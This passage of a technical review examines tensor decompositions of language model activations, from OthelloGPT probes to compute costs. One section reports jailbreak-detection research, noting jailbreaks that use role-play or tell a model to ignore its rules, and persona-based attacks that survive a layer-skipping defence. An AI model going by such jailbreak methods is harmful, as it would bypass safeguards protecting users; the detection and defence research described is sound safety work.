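The best evidence of products comes from a model that plays a board game. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) studied OthelloGPT, an eight-layer transformer with 512 hidden dimensions that other researchers had trained on 20 million lists of Othello moves. Earlier work had shown that its activations contain the state of the board. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations, can read each of the 64 squares as empty, the current player's or the opponent's. This takes 64 × 3 = 192 separate directions.

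Lee and colleagues asked whether those directions share parts. Their probe learns a vector r_s with 52 entries for every square s and a vector f_c with two entries for every colour c, where "empty" counts as a colour. It also learns an array M that turns an activation h into a 52 × 2 matrix. The score for colour c on square s is

score(s, c) = Σ_p Σ_q Σ_k r_s[p] · f_c[q] · M[p,q,k] · h[k]

This probe read the board with 99% accuracy, as the 192 directions did, but used 57.5% as many parameters. Simply compressing the 192 directions to the same number of parameters reduced their accuracy to 85%.

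The formula also shows which decomposition suits the structure. The direction that the probe uses for square s and colour c is

w[s,c,k] = Σ_p Σ_q M[p,q,k] · r_s[p] · f_c[q]

This is a Tucker decomposition of a squares × colours × hidden dimensions tensor, with M as the core. Every square vector can combine with every colour vector, which CP does not allow. To write it in CP form, we make each pair (p, q) a separate component with three factors: entry p of the square vectors, which is a pattern over the 64 squares; entry q of the colour vectors, which is a pattern over the three colours; and the direction M[p,q,·]. The CP rank is therefore at most 52 × 2 = 104, and it is exactly 104 if the 104 directions, the 52 square patterns and the two colour patterns are each linearly independent sets. Each colour pattern appears in 52 components, which again makes the components non-unique.

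To test whether the model uses what the probe found, Lee and colleagues changed the colour of a square inside the probe's matrix, converted the change back into an activation, and added it to the model's activations at every layer. On 1,000 held-out games, the model's predicted moves then matched the legal moves of the altered board with almost no errors. The researchers tuned the strength of the change separately for each example, which makes the result look somewhat better than a fixed strength would. Adding one of the original 192 directions also worked almost perfectly, so the test doesn't show that the model uses products rather than a plain list of directions.

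The probe's 99% accuracy does not show that OthelloGPT's activations have the structure that CP assumes. Lee and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on artificial activations, in which every combination of square and colour had its own random vector, and it also reached 99%. The square vectors are better evidence. In OthelloGPT, the distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were, against 24% for the artificial activations, so the model's directions reflect the layout of the board. Lee and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the model computes tensor products, and their method works only if the researcher knows in advance to look for squares and colours.

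### Words and their roles

Two papers from August 2026 apply the same idea to language. They describe a sentence as a set of pairs, each with a filler (a word) and a role (its place in the structure). "Cats chase dogs" has "cats" as subject, "chase" as verb and "dogs" as object. Each word has a vector f and each role has a vector r, and the activation is approximately

W(Σ f ⊗ r) + b

where W is a linear map, b is a constant vector and the sum runs over the pairs. If we set out all possible pairs as a words × roles × hidden dimensions tensor, this is again a Tucker decomposition, with W as the core.

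McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested the formula by replacing a model's activations with the formula's output. They did this most thoroughly in GPT-OSS-20b, an open OpenAI model, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. With the best choice of roles, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on every task. When they edited the pairs for "The economists stopped the polite tourists" to move "polite" from the object to the subject, the model answered as if the economists were polite. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%.

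In GPT-OSS, roles specific to the task, such as "adjective of the object", worked better on all six tasks than roles based on a token's position in the sequence. This suggests that a mode for grammatical or logical roles would suit such tasks better than a mode for position. But McCoy and colleagues studied the activation at the full stop after a complex sentence in seven language models, and found that roles based on a word's position counted from both ends of the sentence worked much better than syntactic roles. The right choice of mode may therefore depend on which activations a researcher studies.

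McCoy and colleagues also checked whether the model combines words and roles by a rule or has a separate direction for every pair. They fitted the formula on data that left out certain pairs, such as every list with the letter C in third place, and then tested it on those pairs. In most cases it did far better than it could have if each pair had an unrelated direction. This is good evidence that the pairs share parts, but the researchers supplied those parts by hand, so the test shows only that their choice works.

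Zhang and McCoy fitted the same formula to their fixed sentence pattern. For a grid of subjects, verbs and objects, it reduces to a constant plus one term each for the subject, verb and object. This additive structure is the same as in the model of five processes and has the same consequence for CP. The formula explained over 90% of the variance in models designed to produce sentence embeddings, and over 60% at the full stop in ordinary language models. The remainder would have to contain any component that depends on a particular combination of subject and object, along with whatever the fit failed to capture. A researcher who wants to rely on CP's uniqueness should therefore subtract the averages for each subject, verb and object before fitting. If little is left, CP is unsuitable for that grid.

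### Structure found without labels

All the evidence for structure so far comes from synthetic data or from roles that researchers specified. Song and Zhong, by contrast, started with the prompts × positions × hidden dimensions tensor of pretrained models and used no labels. They split each activation into four terms:

activation = overall mean + position term + context term + residual

The position term is the average activation at one position across prompts, and the context term is the average activation in one prompt across positions, each minus the overall mean. Any tensor can be split this way, so the interesting result is the geometry of the terms. The position terms trace a smooth curve in about 11 dimensions in GPT-2 and about 9 in Llama 2. The context terms cluster by document and topic. The two sets are nearly at right angles in GPT-2, with an average cosine of 0.05, and somewhat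 less so in Llama 2, at 0.19.

In CP form, the position terms need about ten components that are constant across prompts, and the context terms need components that are constant across positions. Components within each group can mix, as in the crossed grids. On web text, the size of the position terms relative to the activations with the overall mean removed is 0.84 in GPT-2 but 0.14 in Llama 2. A CP fit to GPT-2 might therefore use its first ten or so components for position alone. These would be real features of the model, but they would reveal little about what the text means. Song and Zhong found much the same curve when they gave BLOOM, another model, sequences of random tokens.

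The residual is where features tied to particular words in particular prompts end up, and it is also where positions fail to line up.

### Curves, superposition and neurons

Even with perfect alignment, a concept may not have a single direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) filled templates with different ages, temperatures, colours and days of the week, and recorded activations at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. The activations for each concept lay along a curved shape, or manifold, with similar values close together. Days of the week formed a loop. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the model's predictions also changed smoothly.

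CP can describe a circle with components that aren't individually meaningful, even though the plane they span is. Suppose the seven days of the week lie at equal distances around a circle, and all the prompts mention the day at the same position. Two components describe the circle exactly. One of them might have the strengths 1, 0.62, −0.22, −0.90, −0.90, −0.22 and 0.62 from Monday to Sunday. A researcher might well label it "near Monday", but it stands for no particular day. Because both components have the same position profile, any other pair of axes in the plane would fit equally well, including a pair in which one axis peaks on Thursday.

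SAEs have a similar problem. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs often split a curve into many latents, some of which respond to one stretch of it and others to several. They then looked for groups of latents that tend to be active together or tend not to be. This recovered some of the curves they already knew from templates and some new ones, so some of the evidence for curves in pretrained models doesn't depend on labels. Bilinear autoencoders, whose latents are products of linear functions of an activation, are another attempt to find curves.

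The number of features is another obstacle. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) found that language models contain both neurons with a single clear meaning and features in superposition. If most features are active only on scattered tokens, a few components that cover all prompts can describe only broad patterns.

In late 2026, several researchers challenged the usual account of superposition. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that the field had misread the early evidence and that most neurons are understandable as they are. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job if positive and negative activations are counted separately. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), found that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions can capture what they do. Shone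 and Dunlap examined what neurons add to the activation as well as what makes them fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

If this is right, it weakens the case for decomposing activations at all, since the network already contains the parts. But it doesn't make the activations any simpler for CP, because the neurons' directions must overlap heavily even if each neuron has a clear function. LLaMA-3-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in total, and all of them write into the same 4,096 hidden dimensions.

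The number of neurons that matter on each token is also large, and it grows with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token for their prediction error to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. A different set of neurons can matter on each token, so a CP decomposition with a few dozen components could at most describe how large groups of neurons vary together.

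## What has CP decomposition found in language model activations so far?

Researchers have shown that a classifier can recognise jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety rules) from a prompt's strengths in 20 CP components. No one seems to have shown that any individual CP component of a language model's activations has a meaning.

Only Kadali and Papalexakis appear to have fitted a CP decomposition to language model activations, in two papers. In their August 2026 survey, Tarasov and colleagues describe interpretability as the least developed use of tensor methods for language models, apart from tokenization, the step that cuts text into tokens. They name three substantive works, none of which fits a CP decomposition to activations. One analyses weights, one adds products of latents to a sparse autoencoder, and one rewrites a whole transformer as a four-mode tensor for each input.

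### Telling jailbreaks from ordinary prompts

In the larger study, from February 2026, Kadali and Papalexakis examined eight open models with 2.8 to 8 billion parameters. Three were base models, trained only to predict text, and three were related models trained to follow instructions. The seventh was a version of LLaMA-3.1-8B with its trained tendency to refuse harmful requests removed. The eighth was Mamba, which reads text by updating a running memory instead of using attention. The prompts came from a public dataset in which each prompt is labeled jailbreak or benign. Most of the jailbreaks used role-play or told the model to ignore its rules.

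Kadali and Papalexakis built two prompts × positions × hidden dimensions tensors at every layer, one from the outputs of the attention step and one from the outputs of the whole layer. They decomposed each tensor with R = 20, which gives each prompt 20 numbers, its entries in the prompt vectors a_1 to a_20. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the label from these numbers alone.

The classifier did well on all eight models, often from the early layers onwards. The layer-by-layer scores appear only as graphs, but exact figures exist for a smaller first study, *Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2025). It applied the same method to 240 prompts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model, and 400 prompts in Mamba. These are the GPT-J scores, in percent, for two of the four classifiers:

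| Layer | Attention output, random forest | Attention output, linear classifier | Layer output, random forest | Layer output, linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.5 | 77.1 | 67.5 | 52.9 |
| 5 | 80.4 | 77.1 | 70.0 | 53.7 |
| 15 | 90.0 | 77.1 | 69.6 | 76.2 |
| 16 | 92.5 | 77.1 | 70.0 | 75.8 |
| 26 | 94.5 | 77.1 | 79.2 | 75.4 |
| 27 | 90.1 | 77.1 | 90.4 | 93.3 |

The paper labels the scores F1, which combines the share of flagged prompts that are jailbreaks with the share of jailbreaks that the classifier flags. But every Mamba score is, within rounding, a whole number divided by its 400 prompts, so the figures are probably plain accuracy. Kadali and Papalexakis don't give the proportion of jailbreaks. If it was about half, the linear classifier barely beat guessing on GPT-J's early layer outputs, and only the last layer's output separated jailbreaks from other prompts well. In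 2026 they reported reliable separation at early layers too, without discussing the difference.

The linear classifier scored exactly 77.1% on the attention outputs at all six layers, which is odd. It may have relied on something that hardly changes with depth, such as prompt length. All prompts in a tensor need the same number of positions, so researchers have to pad the short ones or cut the long ones. With padding, a component could just reflect prompt length. Kadali and Papalexakis report no check for this in either study.

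### What the scores leave open

As with the monkey recordings, even perfect classification would not show that the individual components are meaningful. A linear classifier gives a prompt with component strengths a the score a · w + b, where w holds one weight per component. If we mix the components with an invertible matrix Q, as in a matrix factorisation, the strengths become aQ, and the weights Q⁻¹w give every prompt the same score as before. With R = 20, the fitted components are probably unique by Kruskal's condition, but linear classification does not depend on that uniqueness.

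A random forest does depend on the choice of components, because each decision in its trees uses a single component. Its lead on GPT-J's attention outputs might mean that individual components carry useful signals. The lead could also come from differences in scale, which don't affect a forest but can make the other classifiers miss a small component next to a large one. Kadali and Papalexakis don't mention rescaling the strengths.

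They also don't report how much of the activations the 20 components explain, so the fit could be close or very poor. In the 2026 study they used only one rank, and they report no comparison between random starts. They also didn't compare CP with principal component analysis or with a linear probe on the original activations. Each prompt's average activation across positions would have been an easy baseline. Song and Zhong found that these averages cluster by topic without any CP fit.

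### How well simpler methods do

Similar baselines exist for a different task, detecting false answers. Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, applied a Tucker decomposition to activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.1-8B. Because answers vary in length, they first removed the token mode by keeping only summary statistics for each layer and hidden dimension. These were the largest value across the answer's tokens, a high and a low percentile, and the same two percentiles for the change between layers. They then compressed nine middle layers to four or five combinations and the hidden dimensions to 64 directions. A random forest used the resulting 896 numbers to predict whether the answer was false.

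The table compares this with two other ways of producing 896 numbers, on two question sets, TruthfulQA and TyDiQA. The score is the probability, in percent, that the detector ranks a random false answer above a random correct one, so guessing gives 50.

| Compression | Qwen, TruthfulQA | Qwen, TyDiQA | LLaMA, TruthfulQA | LLaMA, TyDiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tucker | 87.8 | 87.8 | 89.2 | 82.5 |
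| Principal component analysis | 88.1 | 87.5 | 88.4 | 82.0 |
| Random directions | 82.9 | 85.4 | 84.3 | 77.2 |

Principal component analysis came within 0.8 points of Tucker in every case, and random directions came within 5.3. A classifier can therefore do well on compressed activations even if the compression found no meaningful parts. Sharma and colleagues also tried keeping a coarse token mode by dividing each answer into two, four or eight blocks. With the same summaries in each block, this raised the score by at most 0.37 points. The main benefit of the tensor format was its smaller size. For Qwen, it needed 1.15 million fitted numbers, compared with 45.6 million for principal component analysis. It also scored up to five points higher in several tests with few labelled questions, but not in all of them.

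Much of the signal was already present in the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. In a test of single layers of Qwen, the embeddings gave 76.5% on TyDiQA and 82.3% on TruthfulQA, compared with 88.2% and 87.5% for the best layers. Wording alone might likewise explain a good part of the jailbreak results, because role-play instructions have a distinctive vocabulary that a classifier could recognise without any information about intent. Kadali and Papalexakis instead take the early separation as a sign that the model encodes adversarial intent soon after the input embedding.

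Sharma and colleagues also rescaled and clipped their data, because a few hidden dimensions have far larger values than the rest and would otherwise dominate the fit. CP has the same problem because it minimises squared error. Kadali and Papalexakis don't describe any rescaling or clipping, so some of their 20 components may mainly reflect those few dimensions.

### Skipping the flagged layers

Kadali and Papalexakis went on to test whether their classifiers could help stop jailbreaks. They used the LLaMA model without trained refusals, so that its own safety training could not take the credit. The test set had 100 jailbreak and 100 benign prompts that they had not used for fitting. The procedure for each prompt was as follows:

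1. Take an activation vector x from each layer and compute its dot products with the 20 hidden-dimension vectors from the instruction-tuned LLaMA.
2. Use logistic regression on these 20 numbers to estimate, for each layer, the probability that the prompt is a jailbreak.
3. Skip every layer where this probability exceeds 0.7.

This stopped 78 of the 100 jailbreaks and left the answers to 94 of the 100 benign prompts unharmed. Skipping only the attention steps stopped 61 jailbreaks and left 92 benign answers unharmed. Most of the 22 jailbreaks that still worked gave the model a persona and reinforced it throughout the prompt. Kadali and Papalexakis suggest that some attacks spread their influence over many layers without reaching the threshold in any of them.

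The experiment uses very little of the CP decomposition. If the columns of W are the 20 directions, step 1 computes Wᵀx, which is not the same as the strengths CP would assign to a new prompt. Logistic regression then uses the score

w · (Wᵀx) + b = (Ww) · x + b

so at each layer the 20 directions reduce to a single one, Ww, as in an ordinary linear probe. The position vectors are not involved. A comparison with a probe trained directly on x would show whether CP contributed anything.

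It is also unclear why the jailbreaks failed. Kadali and Papalexakis counted a jailbreak as stopped if the output was cut short, repetitive or incoherent, but a model without several of its layers may produce such text for any prompt. They don't say how many of the 78 outputs were of this kind, how many of the jailbreaks worked on the intact model, or what happens if one skips the same number of randomly chosen layers. The 94 successes on benign prompts may be due more to accurate detection than to skipping layers being harmless, because a benign prompt with no flagged layers runs through the complete model.

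The test jailbreaks also came from the same collection as the training jailbreaks, so variants of one template could have appeared in both sets and raised the score. In Sharma and colleagues' study, letting answers to the same question appear in both the training and test sets raised the Tucker detector's score by 2 to 12 points. Neither jailbreak set included attacks generated by an optimisation algorithm.

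Kadali and Papalexakis caution that good separation at a layer is not evidence that the layer causes the jailbreak. Skipping the layer removes everything it would have added to the activation, so it doesn't isolate any one component.

Matena and Raffel (2023), in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, had come closer to testing individual components, but they didn't decompose activations. For each example i, they used a Fisher matrix F_i, which describes how small changes to the model's parameters would affect its output probabilities. They approximated these matrices with a shared set of components:

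F_i ≈ Σ_r a_r[i] · g_r g_rᵀ, with all a_r[i] ≥ 0

Stacking the matrices gives an examples × parameters × parameters tensor, and the formula is a CP decomposition in which two of each component's three factor vectors are equal. Matena and Raffel then changed the model's parameters to try to disrupt one chosen component. No one seems to have done anything comparable for CP components of activations.

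### Reading the components of agents' runs

The most explicit attempt to interpret individual components analyzes the text that models produce. In *Every Response Counts*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026), including Papalexakis, studied systems in which several language model agents work together on a problem. They ran each system ten times on the same problem and used a separate model to turn the text of each step into a vector. They used PARAFAC2 because the number of steps varies between agents and runs.

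They mainly wanted to estimate how reliable a system's answer is. They fitted PARAFAC2 at several ranks and added up the reconstruction errors, because they expected runs that agree with one another to be easier to compress. A high total predicted a wrong answer better than the competing methods did in all 27 combinations of system, model and question set in their main comparison. The scores ranged from 55% to 75%, where guessing gives 50%. But this measure depends on what the components fail to capture, so its success is little evidence that the components are meaningful.

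To interpret a component, Chen and colleagues find the agents and runs in which it is strongest, then read the steps with the largest weights and look for what those steps have in common. In their one worked example, the problem asked for the sum of all the different values that three digits could take. One component was strong in runs where an agent found the right digits but also added repeated values. Its average strength for that agent was 1.15 in the wrong runs and 0.50 in the correct ones.

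Chen and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and it is weak even as an example. The component's strength averages 1.15 across the wrong runs, but two of those runs have strengths of 2.33 and 1.83. With only ten runs in total, the other wrong runs can have averaged at most about 0.84, not far above the 0.57 reported for one correct run. Chen and colleagues also used the same ten runs to interpret the component and to check that interpretation. If they looked through several components, one could differ this much between correct and wrong runs by chance.

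The procedure would be harder to use on CP components of activations, because each component has the same position profile in every prompt, and the positions it weights most may hold unrelated words from one prompt to the next.

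## What would it cost to decompose the activations of a larger model?

Fitting 20 components to one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model takes little compute, and that would still be true for a model 100 times as large. The compute required becomes substantial when the number of components approaches the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

### Counting the numbers and the operations

LLaMA-3-8B has 32 layers and a hidden dimension d of 4,096. For 10,000 prompts of 512 tokens each, or 5.12 million tokens in total, the prompts × positions × hidden dimensions tensor for one layer has 2.1 × 10¹⁰ entries, and the tensors for all 32 layers have 6.7 × 10¹¹. At two bytes per entry, one layer takes up 42 gigabytes and the whole model 1.3 terabytes.

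In alternating least squares, most of the work of updating the prompt vectors is to multiply each prompt's numbers by the matching entries of every component's template and add up the products. That takes one multiplication and one addition for each entry and each component:

operations per update ≈ 2 × N × T × d × R

The other two modes require the same amount of computation. *A Practical Randomized CP Tensor Decomposition* (Battaglino, Ballard and Kolda, 2017) identifies this as the most expensive step. The table shows the computation required for one layer at R = 20 and at R = 16,000, which is about four times d and would be a small dictionary for an SAE. The times assume 10¹⁴ operations per second, which one data-centre GPU can reach on large matrix multiplications.

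| | R = 20 | R = 16,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 8.4 × 10¹¹ operations, 0.008 seconds | 6.7 × 10¹⁴ operations, 6.7 seconds |
| One round of three updates | 2.5 × 10¹² operations, 0.025 seconds | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ operations, 20 seconds |
| 100 rounds | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ operations, 2.5 seconds | 2.0 × 10¹⁷ operations, 34 minutes |

A language model uses roughly two operations per parameter for each token it processes. Producing the activations therefore takes about 8 × 10¹⁶ operations, or 14 minutes at the same speed. Even at R = 16,000, one round over all 32 layers takes slightly fewer operations than that, so the amount of arithmetic is not the first obstacle.

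### Moving the data

Every update uses every entry of the tensor. One layer's 42 gigabytes fit into the memory of a large GPU, but a tensor that includes all the layers does not. Reading the data from a disk at 5 gigabytes per second takes 8.4 seconds for one pass over one layer, which is a thousand times as long as the arithmetic takes at R = 20. Discarding the activations and running the model again for each pass would be slower, taking 14 minutes for the whole model instead of four and a half.

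Saving partial results and reusing them reduces the number of passes. Ballard, Hayashi and Kannan (2018) do this with a scheme called a dimension tree in *Parallel Nonnegative CP Decomposition of Dense Tensors*. For example, the prompt update and the position update both need the product of every activation with every hidden-dimension vector, so computing these products once saves one of the three passes in each round. But storing them takes an array of N × T × R numbers, which at R = 16,000 is about four times as large as the layer's own tensor.

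### Costs that grow faster than R

The products alone don't give the new prompt vectors, because the templates overlap. The computer also has to solve a system of R equations for each prompt. All the prompts share one R × R matrix, whose entry for components r and s is

V[r,s] = (b_r · b_s) × (c_r · c_s)

At R = 16,000, this matrix takes up about one gigabyte, and solving the systems adds about 1% to the computation in each update. At R = 1,000,000, it has 10¹² entries and takes up 4 terabytes at four bytes per entry. Factorising it takes about 3.3 × 10¹⁷ operations, eight times as many as computing the products for the example layer. The number of operations grows with the cube of R for the factorisation, but only in proportion to R for the products.

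The prompt vectors add R numbers to a CP decomposition for every additional prompt, whereas an SAE has a fixed number of weights however much text researchers train it on. At these ranks, Domanov and De Lathauwer's uniqueness condition also requires at least as many prompts as components, so the 10,000 prompts in the example are too few to meet it with 16,000 components. A million components would need a million prompts, and the prompt vectors alone would hold 10¹² numbers. One layer's tensor would grow to 4.2 terabytes, and a single update would take about 12 hours on the GPU assumed above, not counting the time to solve any equations. If the number of prompts has to grow in proportion to R, the computation needed for the products grows with R² instead of R.

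### Slow convergence and restarts

A fit can take many rounds. Battaglino and colleagues limited each run to 200 rounds on artificial tensors with only five true components. Alternating least squares from random starts and their own randomised methods each reached that limit in at least one run. Convergence tends to be slowest when components have similar factor vectors, and a language model with many related features probably has such components.

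Restarts multiply this computing time. *ReLATE* (Helal, Checconi and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical workflow that repeats the fit from several starts and at many ranks. Even for fairly small datasets, this can take 400 runs for each way of preparing the data, or 40,000 rounds at 100 rounds per run. The arithmetic for that many rounds on one layer would take 17 minutes at R = 20 and nine days at R = 16,000. At the higher rank, all 32 layers would take about ten months. Ten restarts at R = 16,000 alone would take five and a half hours per layer, or about a week for the whole model. A company with thousands of GPUs could easily run either, but the full workflow would be a large project for a small academic group.

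### Compressing first

One remedy is to fit a Tucker decomposition, run CP on its small core tensor, and convert the resulting vectors back to full length. *Activation Map Compression through Tensor Decomposition for Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Quélennec et al., 2024) uses the Tucker step to save memory while training image networks. For each mode, its method keeps just enough of the main directions of variation to preserve a chosen share of the variance. If 500 directions were enough for the prompts, 64 for the positions and 512 for the hidden dimensions, the core of the example tensor would have 16 million entries, 1,280 times fewer than the original, and each CP update would require less computation by the same factor.

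The compression discards whatever contributes little variance, including rare features. Suppose a feature appears on one token in 100,000 and accounts for half of the activation's squared length on that token. It contributes about 0.0005% of the tensor's squared size, so compression that keeps 99% of the squared size would probably remove it. Compression also leaves less room for superposition, because Kruskal's condition guarantees uniqueness only up to 537 components for a core of 500 × 64 × 512.

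Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable CP Decomposition for Tensor Learning using GPU Tensor Cores*, instead compress the tensor into many small cubes whose entries are random weighted sums of all the tensor's entries. They decompose each cube separately, match the components across cubes, and solve for the full-length vectors that would have produced all the cubes. This works only if every cube has a unique decomposition. Their cubes measured 50 × 50 × 50, a size for which Kruskal's condition guarantees uniqueness for at most 74 components.

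### Solving smaller regressions

The regressions in alternating least squares have far more equations than unknowns. Each prompt has about 2.1 million equations (512 × 4,096) for its R strengths. Battaglino and colleagues therefore use only a random sample of the equations for each update. In their experiments, 10 R ln R equations were enough. At R = 20 this is about 600 equations, so the prompt update takes about 1/3,500 of the computation.

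The saving disappears at high rank. At R = 16,000, the same rule requires 1.5 million of the 2.1 million equations. The sampled regression also cannot use the shortcut that gives the matrix V from a few dot products, so the computer has to process all the sampled equations directly. By Battaglino and colleagues' operation counts, this would take about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ operations, twice as many as the full update. They tested the rule only up to R = 20, so it may not hold at such high ranks.

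At low rank, sampling reduces accuracy only slightly. Battaglino and colleagues tested it on recordings from 72 gas sensors in 899 experiments. Sampling cut the time from 205 seconds to 54, while the relative error rose from 27.6% to 28.5%. On artificial tensors with 10% noise, it recovered the true components better than the full method, perhaps because sampling makes it harder to fit the noise. However, sampling loses the guarantee that the error never rises from one update to the next, which makes it harder to know when to stop.

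Uniform sampling can easily miss rare features. Each update of the hidden-dimension vectors at R = 20 would sample about 600 of the 5.12 million tokens, so a feature that appears on one token in 100,000 would be in the sample about once in 170 updates. *Practical Leverage-Based Sampling for Low-Rank Tensor Decomposition* (Larsen and Kolda, 2020) instead samples equations more often if they have high leverage scores, which measure how strongly each equation affects the solution. But the scores depend only on the current factor vectors, so a feature that no component represents yet does not make its tokens more likely to be sampled.

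Their guarantee requires a number of equations proportional to R², which at R = 16,000 is more than any of the three regressions contains. In *Distributed-Memory Randomized Algorithms for Sparse Tensor CP Decomposition*, Bharadwaj, Malik and colleagues (2022) also implement a version that samples from the exact leverage scores. This version requires a number of equations roughly proportional to R, but drawing each sample takes longer.

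### Small steps and streams

Stochastic gradient methods update the factor vectors without solving the regressions. Each update compares a small batch of data with the current reconstruction and moves the vectors slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Researchers train SAEs in much the same way. Because these methods don't need the R × R matrix, they are the most plausible route to a million components. *A Block-Randomized Stochastic Method with Importance Sampling for CP Tensor Decomposition* (2021) combines such updates with leverage-based sampling to converge faster than with uniform batches.

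However, the researcher has to choose the step size, and a bad choice can spoil the result. Battaglino and colleagues cite a related method by Vervliet and De Lathauwer, which used blocks of the same gas recordings. When the experiments were classified using its components, the error rate was 0.3 to 0.8% with a special rule for the step size and 5% without it.

A streaming method would read each batch of prompts once and then delete its activations. It would hold the position and hidden-dimension vectors fixed, solve for the new prompts' strengths, and add the batch to a running total:

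P[k,r] ← P[k,r] + Σ_i Σ_t X[i,t,k] · a_r[i] · b_r[t]

P and a running R × R matrix of overlaps are enough to update the hidden-dimension vectors, and a similar total is used to update the position vectors. The method doesn't need to store the activations or the old prompt strengths. However, the totals from early batches were computed with early, probably poor versions of the vectors, and the method can't correct them once the data is deleted. A researcher could give old batches less weight, but features that appeared only in those batches would fade.

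### The largest problems solved so far

CP software has handled tensors of about the size of the example, but at far lower ranks than an SAE dictionary would suggest. These are some of the largest published cases, along with the gas recordings:

| Study | Tensor | R | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Artificial, dense, 10¹² entries | 5 | One GPU with 24 GB of memory | Under 6 hours |
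| Battaglino and colleagues | Gas recordings, dense, 1.7 × 10⁹ entries | 5 | One machine with 32 GB of memory | 54 seconds |
| Larsen and Kolda | Reddit posts, sparse, 4.7 × 10⁹ nonzero entries | 25 | 64 processor cores | 6 hours |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Reddit posts, sparse, 4.7 × 10⁹ nonzero entries | 100 | 512 processor cores | Under 2 minutes |

Zhang and colleagues' tensor has more entries than all 32 layers of the example combined. But they generated it from five random components without adding noise, so it provides little evidence about activations, which a small number of components cannot reproduce exactly. The gas recordings are real data, but they have only a twelfth as many entries as a single layer.

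The Reddit tensor records which users wrote which words in which forums, and nearly all its entries are zero. Sparse methods skip the zeros, which wouldn't help with activations because almost all their entries are nonzero. An SAE's latents are mostly zero, so sparse methods could be used on the latents instead. With 100 active latents per token, the example layer would have about 5 × 10⁸ nonzero entries, a ninth as many as the Reddit tensor. But the components would then inherit any faults of the SAE.

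A decomposition that is fast to compute may also fit the data poorly. Larsen and Kolda's 25 components left a relative error of about 94% on the Reddit tensor, with or without sampling. Bharadwaj and colleagues point out that such components can still contain useful patterns.

### From 8 billion parameters to a trillion

Kadali and Papalexakis fitted CP decompositions to models with up to 8 billion parameters. Some open-weight models of 2026 have about a trillion, roughly 125 times as many. After their first study, the two researchers called for larger datasets and more architectures.

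As a model gets larger, its activations grow much more slowly than its parameters. In an ordinary transformer, the number of parameters is roughly proportional to the number of layers times d². If the number of layers and d both grow fivefold, the model has 125 times as many parameters but only 25 times as many activation entries per token. Many very large models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of their weights for each token and can add parameters without lengthening the activations.

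Suppose a trillion-parameter model had 64 layers and a d of 8,192. The 10,000 prompts would produce 5.4 terabytes of activations, four times as much as before. Fitting 20 components to every layer, with 100 rounds per layer, would take 3 × 10¹⁶ operations. If the model used all its parameters for every token, producing the activations would take about 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 300 times as many. A mixture of experts would need fewer, but running the model would probably still take more computation than the decomposition. So the amount of computation CP requires does not explain why nobody seems to have tried it on such models at R = 20.

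It is less clear whether 20 components would still be useful, because a larger model may represent more features. SAE dictionaries give a rough idea of how many components a detailed description would need, and the one for GPT-4 had 16 million latents. CP could need even more, because a feature that appears at different positions in different prompts can require a separate component for each position. With 512-token prompts, even 16,000 such features could require about 8 million components.

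These component counts are higher than the data can determine. With 512 positions and 4,096 hidden dimensions, Domanov and De Lathauwer's condition covers at most 511 × 4,095, or about 2.1 million, components, however many prompts there are. Each prompt also provides only 2.1 million equations, so the strengths of 16 million components in that prompt would have no unique solution. An SAE also has too few equations, but it uses sparsity to choose among the solutions, which ordinary CP does not. Longer prompts would raise both limits, but would also give features more positions to move between.

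No one seems to have measured how the required R grows with model size. A scaling law for CP would relate the error to R, model size and the amount of text. Tarasov and colleagues list scaling as an open problem, but they mean training models whose weights are stored as tensors. inneratom-ai found that the number of neurons needed rose twentyfold across the Gemma 3 family, which is indirect evidence that R would have to grow too, though not necessarily at the same rate.

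A first measurement would take little compute. Researchers could fit 20, 200 and 2,000 components to the activations of several sizes of model from one family, using the same prompts, and compare how quickly the error falls. For a layer of the size used here, 100 rounds at R = 2,000 would take about four minutes.

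## Does building the factorisation into a trained dictionary make it scale?

Unlike a CP decomposition, a trained dictionary doesn't grow with the amount of text, because its encoder computes the latents directly from each new activation. The training program can discard each batch of activations after using it. Researchers have built tensor factorisations into such dictionaries and trained them on activations from models of up to about 2 billion parameters. These dictionaries avoid the storage problem, but the researchers interpret the dictionaries' latents rather than CP components.

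### A crosscoder with factorised weights

The factorised masked crosscoder is the most similar to CP of these dictionaries. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *fmxcoders* and trained it on 500 million tokens from eight layers of Gemma2-2B, a Google model with 2,304 hidden dimensions. Storing all those activations at two bytes per number would take about 18 terabytes, whereas one training batch of 4,096 tokens takes 0.15 gigabytes.

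A standard crosscoder has a separate encoder matrix and decoder matrix for every layer. For a token with activation x_ℓ at layer ℓ, the strength of latent i and the reconstruction of layer ℓ are

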